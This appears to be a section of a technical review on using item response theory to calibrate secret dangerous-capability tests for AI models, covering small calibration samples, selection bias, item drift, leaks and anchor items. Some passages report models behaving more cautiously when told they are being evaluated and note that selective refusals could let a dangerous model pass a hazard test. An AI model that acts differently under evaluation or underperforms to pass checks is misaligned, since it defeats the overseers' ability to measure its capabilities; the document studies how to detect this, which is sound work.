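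By these standards, a dozen AI models are too few even for a rough Rasch calibration. The 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* are enough for a decent one, but too few to meet most recommendations for the two-parameter model. Only public leaderboards with thousands of entries, like the one Kipnis and colleagues used, meet all of these standards.

### Simulations with data like those of AI benchmarks

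The rules of thumb come from human testing, where there are usually many more test-takers than items and abilities are roughly normally distributed. AI results often cover far more items than models, and the models' abilities can form clusters, such as one of small open models and another of the newest commercial ones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these differences matter. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three common item response models, covering 18,000 conditions in all. They therefore knew the true parameters and could check how close each estimate came.

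They compared four estimation methods:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the abilities each model might have, usually assuming a normal distribution, and finds the item parameters that make the answers most likely.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large number of plausible sets of parameters, which shows the uncertainty but takes a lot of computing.
- Variational inference replaces that collection of plausible values with a simpler distribution that is faster to find.
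- A pseudo-Siamese network is a neural network with one branch for the AI models and one for the items. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced this method for language models.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that did scale could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when their abilities weren't normally distributed. Unreliable rankings are more worrying, since many users of IRT want to know which model is better and care little about individual items.

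A hazard tester can avoid some of this, because a table with 13 rows and 100 columns is small enough for the slow classical methods. But no method can make up for how little information 13 rows contain, and they contain even less when the models' abilities are clustered. Suppose six calibration models have an ability of −2 and six have an ability of 2, while an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. There is an 80% chance that all six weak models fail the item and all six strong ones pass it. In that case, the answers only place the difficulty somewhere in the four-logit gap between the two groups, and they put no upper limit on the discrimination. Adding a few models with abilities near 0 would help more than adding another dozen at −2 and 2.

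### Why the best-looking items disappoint

Choosing items by their estimated discrimination adds a further error, even if the individual estimates are right on average. Some items have high estimates only by chance, and a tester who picks the items with the highest estimates will pick many of these.

In an extreme case, all 100 items in a bank have a true discrimination of 1. The tester estimates the discriminations, with the errors from the earlier table, and keeps the ten items with the highest estimates. If the items match the new model's ability, the correct standard error is 0.63, whichever ten the tester keeps.

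| Calibration models | Average estimated discrimination of the ten | Standard error the tester calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.33 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 0.38 |
| 192 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 0.55 |

With 12 calibration models, the calculated error is less than half of the correct one. The selection has not improved the test, but the calculated error makes it look as precise as a test of more than 50 ordinary items. Real items do differ in discrimination, so in practice part of the apparent gain is genuine, but the tester can't tell from the estimates how much.

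The overestimate also distorts the ability estimate. A tester who believes that the ten items have a discrimination of 2.33 expects a small difference in ability to change the pass rate a lot. When a model that is really two logits above the items passes 88% of them, the tester therefore concludes that it is only 0.86 logits above. The 95% interval, 0.04 to 1.68, excludes the true value. In a hazard test with items placed at the threshold, a model far above the threshold would appear to have barely crossed it.

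*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests on real data whether items' discrimination estimates stay the same when the set of models changes. The researchers split their AI models into two random halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked up the same items in the second. Averaged over ten random splits, the items' discrimination in the second half was only 28% of its first-half value on AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

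Items that keep 28% of their discrimination keep about 8% of the peak information estimated from the first half. For HarmBench, the figure is about 14%. These figures are rough because the second half's estimates are noisy too, but those estimates should not be biased in the items' favour, since the items were not chosen using the second half. Each half had close to 100 models, many more than a typical hazard test has.

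The researchers then added priors, which pull unusual discriminations and difficulties towards ordinary values unless the answers strongly support the unusual ones. This was a large improvement: the 25 items now kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while most other items' parameters hardly changed. A test built from the AdvBench items would still have less than half the predicted information.

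Selecting items adaptively can still be worthwhile, as it was for the ten-item tests on HarmBench. But it makes the calculated standard error less reliable, and a tester with only 40 secret items may have no way to check that error.

The simplest protection is to choose the items with one set of models and estimate their parameters with another, because luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. This is practical with 192 models, but with 12 it leaves six for each job.

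Another approach is to track how uncertain each parameter is. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticises selecting items by single best estimates, and notes that this matters most for items that nearly all calibration models passed or nearly all failed. It adds a measure of uncertainty to the neural method of Zhou, Huang and colleagues, so a tester could select items by a cautious estimate of their discrimination, such as the lower end of the plausible range. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* compares ways of carrying the uncertainty into the ability estimate. One repeats the calibration on thousands of resampled sets of test-takers to see how much the parameters vary. With a dozen models, many resampled sets would contain perfect splits, so this method probably works only with larger samples.

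### Related models and exposed items

A calibration set can contain less evidence than its number of models suggests. Models from the same family share training data and often a base model, so they tend to fail the same items. Calibrating on two models from each of 12 families would therefore probably provide less than twice the information of calibrating on one from each.

The problem is common in published calibrations. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they include 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

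Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If M models come in families of m, and the answers of relatives correlate at ρ even after allowing for ability and difficulty, the effective number of models is

M / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation within a family were 0.3, a value used only for illustration, 12 models in four families of three would give as much information as 7.5 unrelated models. The lowest possible error in estimated difficulty would then rise from 0.58 to 0.73. If all the models came from one family, 36 of them would give only as much information as about three unrelated models.

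*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* describes the duplication as harmless for item parameters estimated from a thousand models. It calibrates two random groups of 500 models separately and finds that the two sets of difficulties correlate at 0.992. This shows that 500 models are enough to estimate the difficulties very well for that population. But a random split puts models from the same family in both groups, so the two sets of difficulties would agree even on a quirk that only those families share. The split-half check on AdvBench and HarmBench has the same problem, so the true loss of discrimination for an unfamiliar family could be larger than the check shows.

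A stricter check leaves out one developer's models at a time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) does this with 122 models and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and finds that difficulties and discriminations stay fairly stable. It measures difficulty by an item's pass rate and discrimination by the item's correlation with the rest of the test, which are simpler statistics than IRT parameters. The result is still encouraging for large and varied sets of models. A hazard tester with 12 models from four developers would lose a quarter of the data with each omission, but could at least see how far the estimates move.

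Adding unrelated models would help, but every calibration run on a hosted model sends the secret items to another company. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* collected its answers through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many developers' models. This is convenient for published benchmarks, but with secret virology items it would expose the whole bank to OpenRouter and to every company that hosts one of the models, before the test had measured any new model.

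Running downloadable models on private hardware avoids the exposure, and many are now available. However, they come from relatively few families, and the strongest models are usually not downloadable. A private calibration would therefore tend to estimate parameters well for easy and medium items but poorly for the hardest.

### Making do with few models

The simplest remedy is to stop estimating discrimination. The Rasch model assumes that every item has the same discrimination, so a test can't favor items whose estimates are too high by chance. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, compared the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter formulas on 22 datasets with 172 AI models in total. The two- and three-parameter formulas predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch formula, which the researchers attributed to the limited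 number of AI models. They also dropped every question that fewer than 30 AI models had answered. That rule would remove every question in a typical dangerous-capability bank.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reaches the opposite conclusion. Its statistical tests reject equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted values vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Both findings can be right, because items can differ a great deal even when there is too little data to show reliably which ones discriminate most. In that case, the errors in the estimates may cancel out the benefit of the extra detail.

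The closest evidence on hazardous knowledge favours giving every item the same discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* used only 19 calibration models in its WMDP-Bio trial, and its two-parameter ability estimates ranked models less accurately than plain percentages did on random items. Rasch estimates, which assume equal discrimination, would probably have avoided that loss of accuracy, but they count a faulty item as much as a good one. Testers can reduce this problem by having experts review the items and by removing any that strong models fail more often than weak ones.

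Priors are a compromise between the Rasch and two-parameter models. How strongly a prior should pull discrimination estimates toward the average depends on how much the true discriminations vary and how large the errors are. If the true discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.5, an item should keep about 87% of its estimated difference from the average with 192 models and an error of 0.19, but only 30% with 12 models and an error of 0.76. So a well-chosen prior takes a small calibration most of the way back to the Rasch model, and the tester gains little from the more complicated formula.

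With a hierarchical prior, the tester estimates the prior's spread from the items themselves, assuming they all come from one population. In *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*, König, Spoden and Frey (2022) simulated many conditions to study such priors for small human samples. They aimed partly to avoid accidentally shrinking the estimates too far, which is a real risk when the prior matters this much. Neither this study nor the AdvBench and HarmBench experiment shows how priors perform on hazardous-knowledge items, because the first simulates human tests and the second concerns refusals.

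Calibration needs fewer models when each answer carries more information. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces passes and failures with the probability that a model passes. In simulations with 100 questions, two test-takers scored with probabilities gave Rasch parameters about as accurate as those from 64 or more scored pass/fail. Takayama and Shimizu also found that probabilities gave smaller errors in the item estimates for any given number of models.

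The Rasch formula makes the result with two test-takers less surprising. If the formula holds exactly and the tester knows the probabilities, ln(P/(1 − P)) equals θ − b, so one model is enough to find the difficulty of every item relative to that model's ability. Real models depart from the formula because each does unexpectedly well or badly on some items, and two models are too few to average that out. Probabilities are also slow to estimate for agent tasks, because the tester has to repeat long runs. If models mostly pass every run of a task or fail every run, as they did in Zhou, Wen and colleagues' coding trial, most of the estimated probabilities will be 0 or 1, and estimating them will add little. The simulations don't show whether hazard items would avoid these problems.

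Truong and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of new questions without running the calibration models on them. They used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to turn each question's text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from those numbers. On questions held back from the fit, the predicted difficulties explained models' answers nearly as well as difficulties from ordinary calibration.

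This could suit secret tests, because a tester can run Llama-3-8B on a private computer and no other company sees the items. But the predictor is hard to train. Truong and colleagues had more than 200,000 questions, and much of their success may come from telling easy datasets from hard ones. A virology tester needs to tell easy virology questions from hard ones, and 100 questions are far too few to learn that from. Two questions can use almost the same words even though only one depends on experience that never appears in print. The 22 datasets cover general knowledge, reasoning and responses to risky requests, but include no test of dangerous capabilities, so we don't know how well the method ranks such items by difficulty. For now, a predicted difficulty seems more useful as the centre of a prior than as a replacement for calibration.

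The same researchers trained a language model to write new questions of a chosen difficulty. On held-out requests, the generated questions came within 0.15 of the target on average, but their difficulty was estimated by the same predictor that had guided the training. A better test used questions generated for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Abilities estimated from these questions correlated at about 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones, though over only eight test models. If such a system were used to write hazard items, experts would have to check every item, and the system itself would become a source of dangerous material.

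Methods designed for few calibration models can also use information from inside the models. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needed only ten calibration models to pick useful items.

RepCore records each model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model produces the end of its answer. It trains a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. It then groups items that produce similar numbers and puts one item from each group in the short test.

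With ten calibration models and 20 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RepCore ranking correlated at 0.87 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.84 for gp-IRT, the method from tinyBenchmarks, and 0.82 for random items. Across three benchmarks and five test lengths, gp-IRT usually predicted the models' scores more accurately than random items did, but it ranked the models worse in 11 of 15 comparisons.

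RepCore needs access to the calibration models' internals, which rules out commercial models unless their developers cooperate. It also trains its network on most of the benchmark's items. The five benchmarks in the study all test general abilities and have between 1,172 and 12,032 items each. A hazard test with 100 items would provide much less training data, and there would also be far less need to shorten it.

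A tester could also roughly estimate difficulty from expert ratings or from how long people take to solve the items. The tester would pay for this once and wouldn't have to show the items to any AI company. But different items are hard for people and for AI models. A question that takes a virologist an hour of searching may be easy for a model trained on the relevant paper. A model may also fail at a step with a software tool that a person would find trivial. Human data on hazard items are also scarce, as in ABC-Bench. A tester could compare the human estimates with the difficulties of items already calibrated, and rely on the estimates only as far as the two agree.

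Pooling results is the one remedy that adds real test-takers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish models' answers to individual items in a common format, and presents OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some of these public datasets are hardly easier to calibrate than a secret test. For sensitive items, the paper allows verified access and release after a fixed delay. Its worked examples use general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, whose items wouldn't help anyone make a weapon if they leaked, though a leak would still spoil the test.

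Hazard testers could gain from sharing less than that. Calibration needs only a table of passes and failures with a code for each item, so evaluators who have run the same items can combine their rows without exchanging the items' text again. They would have to agree on prompts, tools and time limits, because a model given two hours for a task counts as a different test-taker from the same model given ten minutes. A single trusted body, such as a government institute, could go further by holding the item bank and running it on every model that developers submit. Each model would add a row to the table, but it could take years to reach the 100 rows that Linacre advises for item difficulties accurate to within half a logit.

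## When item parameters change from one model generation to the next

A response table that takes years to fill will contain several generations of AI models. Pooling their answers makes sense only if each item's difficulty, relative to the other items, is the same for older and newer models. Scoring a new model with an old calibration, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* does, requires the same assumption.

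### Invariance and drift

Invariance means that an AI model's chance of passing an item depends on the model only through its ability. For every item i and every model m,

P(m passes i) = P_i(θ_m)

where the curve P_i is the same for all models. Two models of equal ability then have equal chances on every item, no matter who built them or when.

When invariance fails between two groups of test-takers or two versions of a test, psychometricians speak of differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for it in benchmarks that exist in several languages, where an item may behave differently in one language than in the others. Item parameter drift is the same failure over time. If an item's difficulty was b_i for the old models and is b_i′ for the new ones, its drift is

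drift_i = (b_i′ − b_i) − c

where c is the average change in difficulty over all the items. In the two-parameter model, discrimination can drift too.

Invariance can also fail more gradually. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for systematic differences in which items each model does relatively well on. It gives each model and item a position in a shared space, and the distance between the two affects the chance of a pass, on top of ability and difficulty. If a new training method moved a whole generation of models towards one group of items, those items would appear to drift.

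### Why a general shift is invisible

The formula for drift subtracts the average change c because c can't be estimated from the responses, no matter how many models or items are tested. The ability scale has no natural zero, so making every item one logit easier has the same effect on the answers as raising every model's ability by one logit.

Relative changes are ambiguous too. Suppose that five of 20 items become one logit easier compared with the other 15. The five items may have leaked while ability stayed the same, or the 15 items may have become one logit harder while ability rose by one logit. Both explanations fit the data equally well. Testers prefer the first because it requires fewer items to change, which is reasonable as long as most of the bank is sound. If 15 of the 20 items had leaked, testers using the same reasoning would wrongly flag the five secret items as faulty.

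To settle the matter, a tester needs information from outside the table, such as good grounds for believing that certain items have stayed secret.

The tester also has to decide which changes in item difficulty should count as changes in ability. If a developer trains a model on laboratory protocols and every virology item becomes easier, the model can probably give more help with virology, and its score on a hazard test should rise. If the items became easier because the model memorised the answer key, the gain should not count as ability, because it doesn't help anyone outside the test.

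### What changes items for AI models

A leaked item can go from hard to trivial in one generation, while the other items stay as difficult as before. Training on similar material has a weaker effect on more items. A newly published paper on growing one family of viruses, for example, may help with six items out of 100.

New ways of running a model also affect some items more than others. Longer reasoning helps with calculation and planning but does little for a fact the model never learned, which a search tool may supply. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as depending jointly on the model's ability, the version of the benchmark, the prompt or agent set-up, the computing budget and the scoring procedure. A change in the set-up or the budget can therefore change the score of the same underlying model.

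If a developer trains a new model to refuse questions about pathogens, the items that sound most dangerous become harder to pass, although the model may know as much as before.

An experiment in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows how hard such changes can be to recognise. The researchers tested AI models on HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a pass, and told them that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits when the instruction covered every item, but by 0.24 to 0.35 when it covered only one category of harm or applied only after a trigger phrase.

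The researchers then used a person-fit statistic to look for unusual answer patterns. It takes the log-probability of a model's answers at its estimated ability, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones gets a low value. With a cut-off that flags 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because uniform caution mostly looks like a different ability, as the identification problem implies.

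Comparing each run with the same model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. But a new model has no earlier estimate, and its predecessor's is a poor substitute because testers expect ability to change between generations. On a knowledge test, where a refusal counts as a failure, uniform caution would make the new model look weaker than it is.

### Five leaked items out of 20

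A simple example gives an idea of the size of these errors. A model takes 20 Rasch items whose difficulty equals its ability, so it should pass ten. Five of them have leaked, and it always passes those. It passes half of the other 15, which makes 12.5 on average. The ability estimate is then too high by

ln(12.5 / 7.5) = 0.51

The standard error of such a test is 0.45, so the leak causes a larger error than chance typically does. In an adaptive test of ten items that includes the same five items, the model passes 7.5 of ten on average, and the estimate is too high by ln 3, or 1.10. This case is plausible because the items that adaptive tests use most also have the most chances to leak.

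| Test | Average passes | Error in ability | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 5 leaked | 12.5 | +0.51 | 0.45 |
| 10 adaptive items, 5 leaked | 7.5 | +1.10 | 0.63 |
| 20 random items from a bank of 40 with 5 leaked | 11.25 | +0.25 | 0.45 |
| 20 items, 5 refused | 7.5 | −0.51 | 0.45 |

A longer test doesn't correct the estimate if the same share of its items has leaked. With 50 leaked items out of 200, the estimate is still 0.51 too high, but the standard error is only 0.14, so the tester would be confident in a wrong answer.

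The score alone is weak evidence of a leak. A model with no leaked items passes 13 or more of 20 items matched to its ability 13% of the time. Person-fit statistics don't help either, because when all the items are equally hard, every pattern with the same number of passes is equally likely under the Rasch model. Leaks are much easier to detect on items that are far too hard for the model. If five leaked items were three logits above its ability, the chance of passing all five without the leak would be less than one in a million. Adaptive tests avoid such items, which makes leaks harder to detect.

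Leaks make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may delay a harmless release. Refusals are more worrying because they can get a dangerous model cleared. Suppose a developer clears a model when its estimate is at least 0.74 logits below the danger threshold, the margin for 95% confidence with 20 items. A model exactly at the threshold would be cleared by chance about 6% of the time, but 30% of the time if it refuses five of the items.

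### Tests on stronger models

The most direct way to study drift would be to calibrate the same items separately on old and new models and compare the parameters. In most of the available evidence, researchers instead choose or calibrate items using weaker models and then check how well the results carry over to stronger ones.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the 14 strongest of 70 language models from the rest. In each group, they measured an item's discrimination as the correlation between passing it and the overall score. Items that discriminated well among the weaker models often did not among the stronger ones. Discriminations agreed much better between groups when they split the models at random, so the mismatch came from the difference in strength.

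They also tried the 100-item tests from tinyBenchmarks. The average scores were fairly accurate, but in the worst case the short test put 12% of model pairs in the wrong order, and these errors were more common among stronger models. They concluded that item response methods are risky for comparing models.

Madaan and colleagues' discrimination result is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. An item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2 is good at separating models with abilities between −1 and 1. Models with abilities of 3 or more pass it over 99% of the time, so the item's correlation with the overall score falls almost to zero among those models, although neither parameter has changed. The paper's plots contain many items like this, which the strong models always passed, and many others that the weak models always failed.

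Later studies tested whether calibrating on weaker models improves predictions for stronger ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with at least 84 models. Each method used a new model's results on 50 items to predict its score on the full benchmark. When old and new models came from the same pool, nearly all the methods beat the plain average of 50 random items. The researchers then calibrated on the weakest half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%. The plain average missed by 4.6 percentage points, about the same as before, but the error for regression on random items rose from 2.9 points to 13.6.

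Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their own, better regression method. They used 30 calibration models, drawn from either the weakest 70% or the weakest 50%, and ran 10% of the items. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Method | Calibrated on similar models | On the weakest 70% | On the weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
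| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Selected items, kernel ridge | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Random items with corrected predictions | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The method that worked best for familiar models became one of the worst. When calibrated on the weakest half of the models, it also ranked the strong models badly, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for random items and 0.87 for gp-IRT.

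Regression probably fails so badly partly because it gives no weight to an item that every calibration model failed, since that item's column contains only zeros. A stronger model that passes the item gets no credit. The penalty on large weights also pulls predictions towards the calibration models' scores. The item response formula extrapolates more sensibly because a higher ability raises the predicted chance of passing each item, including those no model has passed yet. The weighted score that gp-IRT mixes in also reduces the error. In Zhang and colleagues' study, gp-IRT missed by 4.7 points on the stronger models, compared with 5.1 for a version that used the formula alone.

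So IRT degraded much less than regression, but it no longer did any better than choosing items at random. Someone testing a model stronger than all the calibration models would have gained nothing from the calibration.

Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, so their test is not fully independent. Neither study shows that the items drifted, because weak models give poor estimates of the hard items' parameters, and this alone could produce the errors.

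More reassuringly, errors hardly grew when Maia Polo and colleagues extended their test of tinyBenchmarks from about three weeks of later models to three months, and to six months on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. But later models on a public leaderboard are not necessarily much stronger or built differently, and three months is short compared with how long a secret item bank stays in use.

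A fixed set of items can transfer poorly between different kinds of models, even if the models date from the same period. *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (2024) tuned a fixed set on commercial models and tested it on open ones for one benchmark, then did the reverse for a second. The set transferred poorly, which the paper tentatively attributes to the difference between the two groups.

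### Correcting predictions with random items

The last row of the table is the exception to the pattern. The method is called augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, and Zhang and colleagues brought it over from other areas of statistics. It works in four steps:

1. Draw n of the N items at random and run the new model on them.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on an item from the old models' results on that item.
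3. Use the regression to predict the new model's result on all N items, including those it has already answered.
4. Start from the share of items passed, and correct it for how easy or hard the random draw was.

The last step uses the formula

estimate = share passed + (1 − n/N) · (average prediction for unseen items − average prediction for sampled items)

Suppose a model passes 70% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 62% on those 50 and 58% on the rest, so the sampled items were slightly easier. The estimate is 0.70 + 0.95 × (0.58 − 0.62), or 66%.

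If the old models are so weak that every prediction is 20 points too low, both averages are 20 points too low and the error cancels. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The gain over a plain average depends on ρ, the correlation between the predictions and the new model's actual results. At best, the variance falls by a share of ρ²/(1 + n/N). With a correlation of 0.5 and a large benchmark, the variance falls by a quarter and the error by 13%. For the stronger models, Zhang and colleagues measured an average error reduction of 12.6% with 50 items, and AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, the reduction was only 2.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found a similarly small advantage, within the margin of error. *BayesAME* (2026) presents a Bayesian version that matches or beats the original.

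Running more random items helps more than using AIPW with fewer. In Zhang and colleagues' test on stronger models, AIPW with 50 items was off by 4.0 points, while a plain average of 100 random items was off by 3.1. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, AIPW with 50 items beat 100 random ones on average, but not for the models least like the calibration set, which are the ones a hazard tester would care about most.

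The method helps little with a bank of 100 secret items. With 40 random items and a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the error by at most 9%, and the tester has only 40 answers to fit the regression to.

### Running out of hard items

A new model may also be too strong for the bank to measure, even if no item has changed. Drift and an overly easy bank need different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart.

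On a test of 20 Rasch items of difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance of passing each item and a 38% chance of passing all 20. The standard error at that ability is 1.05, more than twice the value for a well-matched model. A tester can therefore see from the standard error that the items are too easy and write harder ones, but cannot detect drift in the item parameters this way.

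The pattern of passes can help distinguish a strong model from one that has seen leaked items. A strong model should do well on all items of similar difficulty, including new ones that no developer has seen. If a model does well only on the old items, a leak is more likely. A perfect score on the old items alone is consistent with either explanation.

Confusion is especially likely for items that no calibration model passed. The calibration gives only a lower limit for their difficulty, so when a new model passes one, the tester can't tell whether the item has become easier.

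### Anchor items and fixed parameters

Examiners who test people deal with drift by regularly replacing items while keeping some old ones, called anchor items, in each new version. Test-takers answer the anchors along with the new items, so the examiner can place both on the old scale.

One method is fixed-parameter calibration, in which the tester keeps the anchors' old parameters and estimates only those of the new items. In *Growing Pains* (April 2026), Habba, Itzhak and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They calibrated a first dataset on a set of reference models, clustered its items by their parameters, and kept one item from each cluster as an anchor. Each time they added a dataset, they estimated its items' parameters while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed, then picked anchors from it too. A new model answers only the anchors, and the abilities estimated from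 its answers predict its scores on the full datasets.

With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the errors did not build up as the suite grew. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ranking from 25 anchors correlated with the full ranking at 0.88, compared with 0.82 for random items. On MMLU subjects, anchors and random items did about equally well with 25 or more items. Choosing the anchors with the highest discrimination gave much larger errors than choosing one from each cluster.

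On the leaderboard data, the method needed about 100 reference models for reliable results and was unstable with 25, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order and report no split of the models by date. Their results show that a tester can extend a suite without recalibrating everything, but not that the anchors keep their difficulty for later models.

*Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (Jewsbury and Nydick, 2026) addresses a related problem at Duolingo, which tries out new questions in its live English test. The method estimates each person's ability from the established items alone, then fits each new item separately. A badly written new item can't distort the scale, because its answers never enter the ability estimates. The method also corrects for error in those estimates, since treating them as exact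 would make new items look less discriminating than they are. A penalty keeps the item parameter estimates finite when an item splits the test-takers perfectly by ability, which often happens with a dozen AI models. Jewsbury and Nydick checked the method in simulations, and it still relies on the established items being sound.

### Pooling separate calibrations

Fixed parameters require each anchor to stay as hard as it was. A tester can relax this by calibrating each period separately and then lining up the scales. Each scale has its own zero and unit, so the conversion has the form

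θ_ref = A · θ + B

Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, choose A and B so that the anchors' curves from the two periods match as closely as possible. A few deviant anchors have limited influence because the method penalises large mismatches less heavily than least squares would. It also removes the 10% of anchors that fit worst, recalculates, and repeats this up to five times. The anchors therefore have to be stable only as a group. The method then combines the evidence about each item from each period, without counting the prior assumptions again for each period.

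The method was tested on a year of data from Duolingo's test, split into four quarters, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of people. The item difficulties combined across quarters correlated at 0.998 with those from a single calibration of all the data, and the discriminations (on a log scale) at 0.991. The method understated the uncertainty by 2% to 9% on average.

This comparison shows that the less demanding method reproduces a pooled calibration. It can't show that pooling was right, because neither calibration would detect a shift common to all the anchors. The method also assumes that no test-taker appears in more than one period, which would be false if a hazard tester ran the same old models every year. And with ten anchors, removing the worst 10% removes exactly one item per round, whether or not that item has drifted.

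### Looking for drifted items

With two separate calibrations, the tester can also test each item for drift by dividing its estimated drift by the standard error. If 12 models answered the item in each period, the standard error of the difference between its two difficulties is at least 0.82 logits, so the difficulty has to move by at least 1.6 logits to be significant at the usual 5% level. In a bank of 40 items, testing at that level would flag about two items by chance even if none had drifted. A stricter level that allows for 40 tests raises the required change to 2.6 logits. With 192 models per period, the required change at this stricter level would be about 0.7 logits.

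Such a test might find a leaked item that every new model passes. It would usually miss smaller changes, such as those from training on similar material. Repeating each run several times reduces the noise in one model's pass rate, but it doesn't show how other models of that generation behave.

A tester with only one new model can't test individual items and has to compare groups of items. For example, the model could take 20 old items and 20 that no developer has seen, all matched to its ability. The difference between the two ability estimates has a standard error of 0.63 logits, so it must exceed 1.24 logits to be significant. About 11 of the 20 old items would have to leak to cause a difference that large on average. If five had leaked, as in the earlier example, the difference would be significant only about 13% of the time.

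Running a random sample of items beside the selected ones takes little extra work and can help reveal errors in the formula or the parameters. If either is wrong, the two sets may predict different pass rates for the whole bank. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) similarly treats disagreement between prediction methods as a sign that a predicted score is unreliable. Leaks still affect the random sample, because it contains leaked items in about the same proportion as the bank, but the effect is smaller than in an adaptive test that favours the leaked items.

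### How many anchors a set of 40 can spare

Every anchor is an old item that developers may have seen several times, so a tester worried about leaks wants few of them. But with few anchors, the link between the old and new scales is imprecise. A common rule of thumb in human testing is to make anchors at least a fifth of the test, or at least eight items out of 40.

That rule assumes many test-takers. Suppose instead that a tester calibrates a 40-item bank on 12 different models in each of two years. Nothing leaks, but the items' relative difficulties wander from one year to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. If the tester links the years by the average difficulty of K anchors, the error of the link is at best

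√( (8/12 + 0.25) / K )

The 8/12 comes from the two calibrations and the 0.25 from item drift. The table combines the linking error with the standard error of a test of 40 matched Rasch items, which is 0.32. The last column gives the number of matched items that would give the same precision if no link were needed.

| Anchors kept | Items replaced | Error of the link | Total error | Equivalent number of items |
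|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 14 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 21 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 27 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 31 |

With ten anchors, linking reduces the test's effective length by about half. More calibration models would help, but even with an unlimited number, the link error with ten anchors would be 0.16, because the anchors' parameters would still change between generations.

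When there are few anchors, a single leaked one can also distort the link. If a leak makes one anchor look three logits easier, linking by the average shift in anchor difficulty overstates every new model's ability by 0.6 logits with five anchors, 0.3 with ten and 0.15 with 20. Using the median shift instead removes most of this error, as long as most of the anchors are sound.

In a 40-item set, keeping about 20 anchors and replacing the rest looks like a reasonable compromise, though each renewal requires writing about 20 new expert items. FUSE's developers also plan to rotate their item bank but have not tried it yet.

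A tester can put new items on the old scale without anchors by running downloaded copies of the old calibration models on them. This works at any time because, unlike a human examinee, a downloaded model never changes and retains nothing from earlier tests. If the tester uses private hardware, no developer sees the items.

Old models that run on a company's servers are less dependable, because the company can change how it serves a model without changing the name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a way to check for this by comparing a served model's answers on 500 items with answers collected earlier. The check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A tester could run it on public items instead of secret ones.

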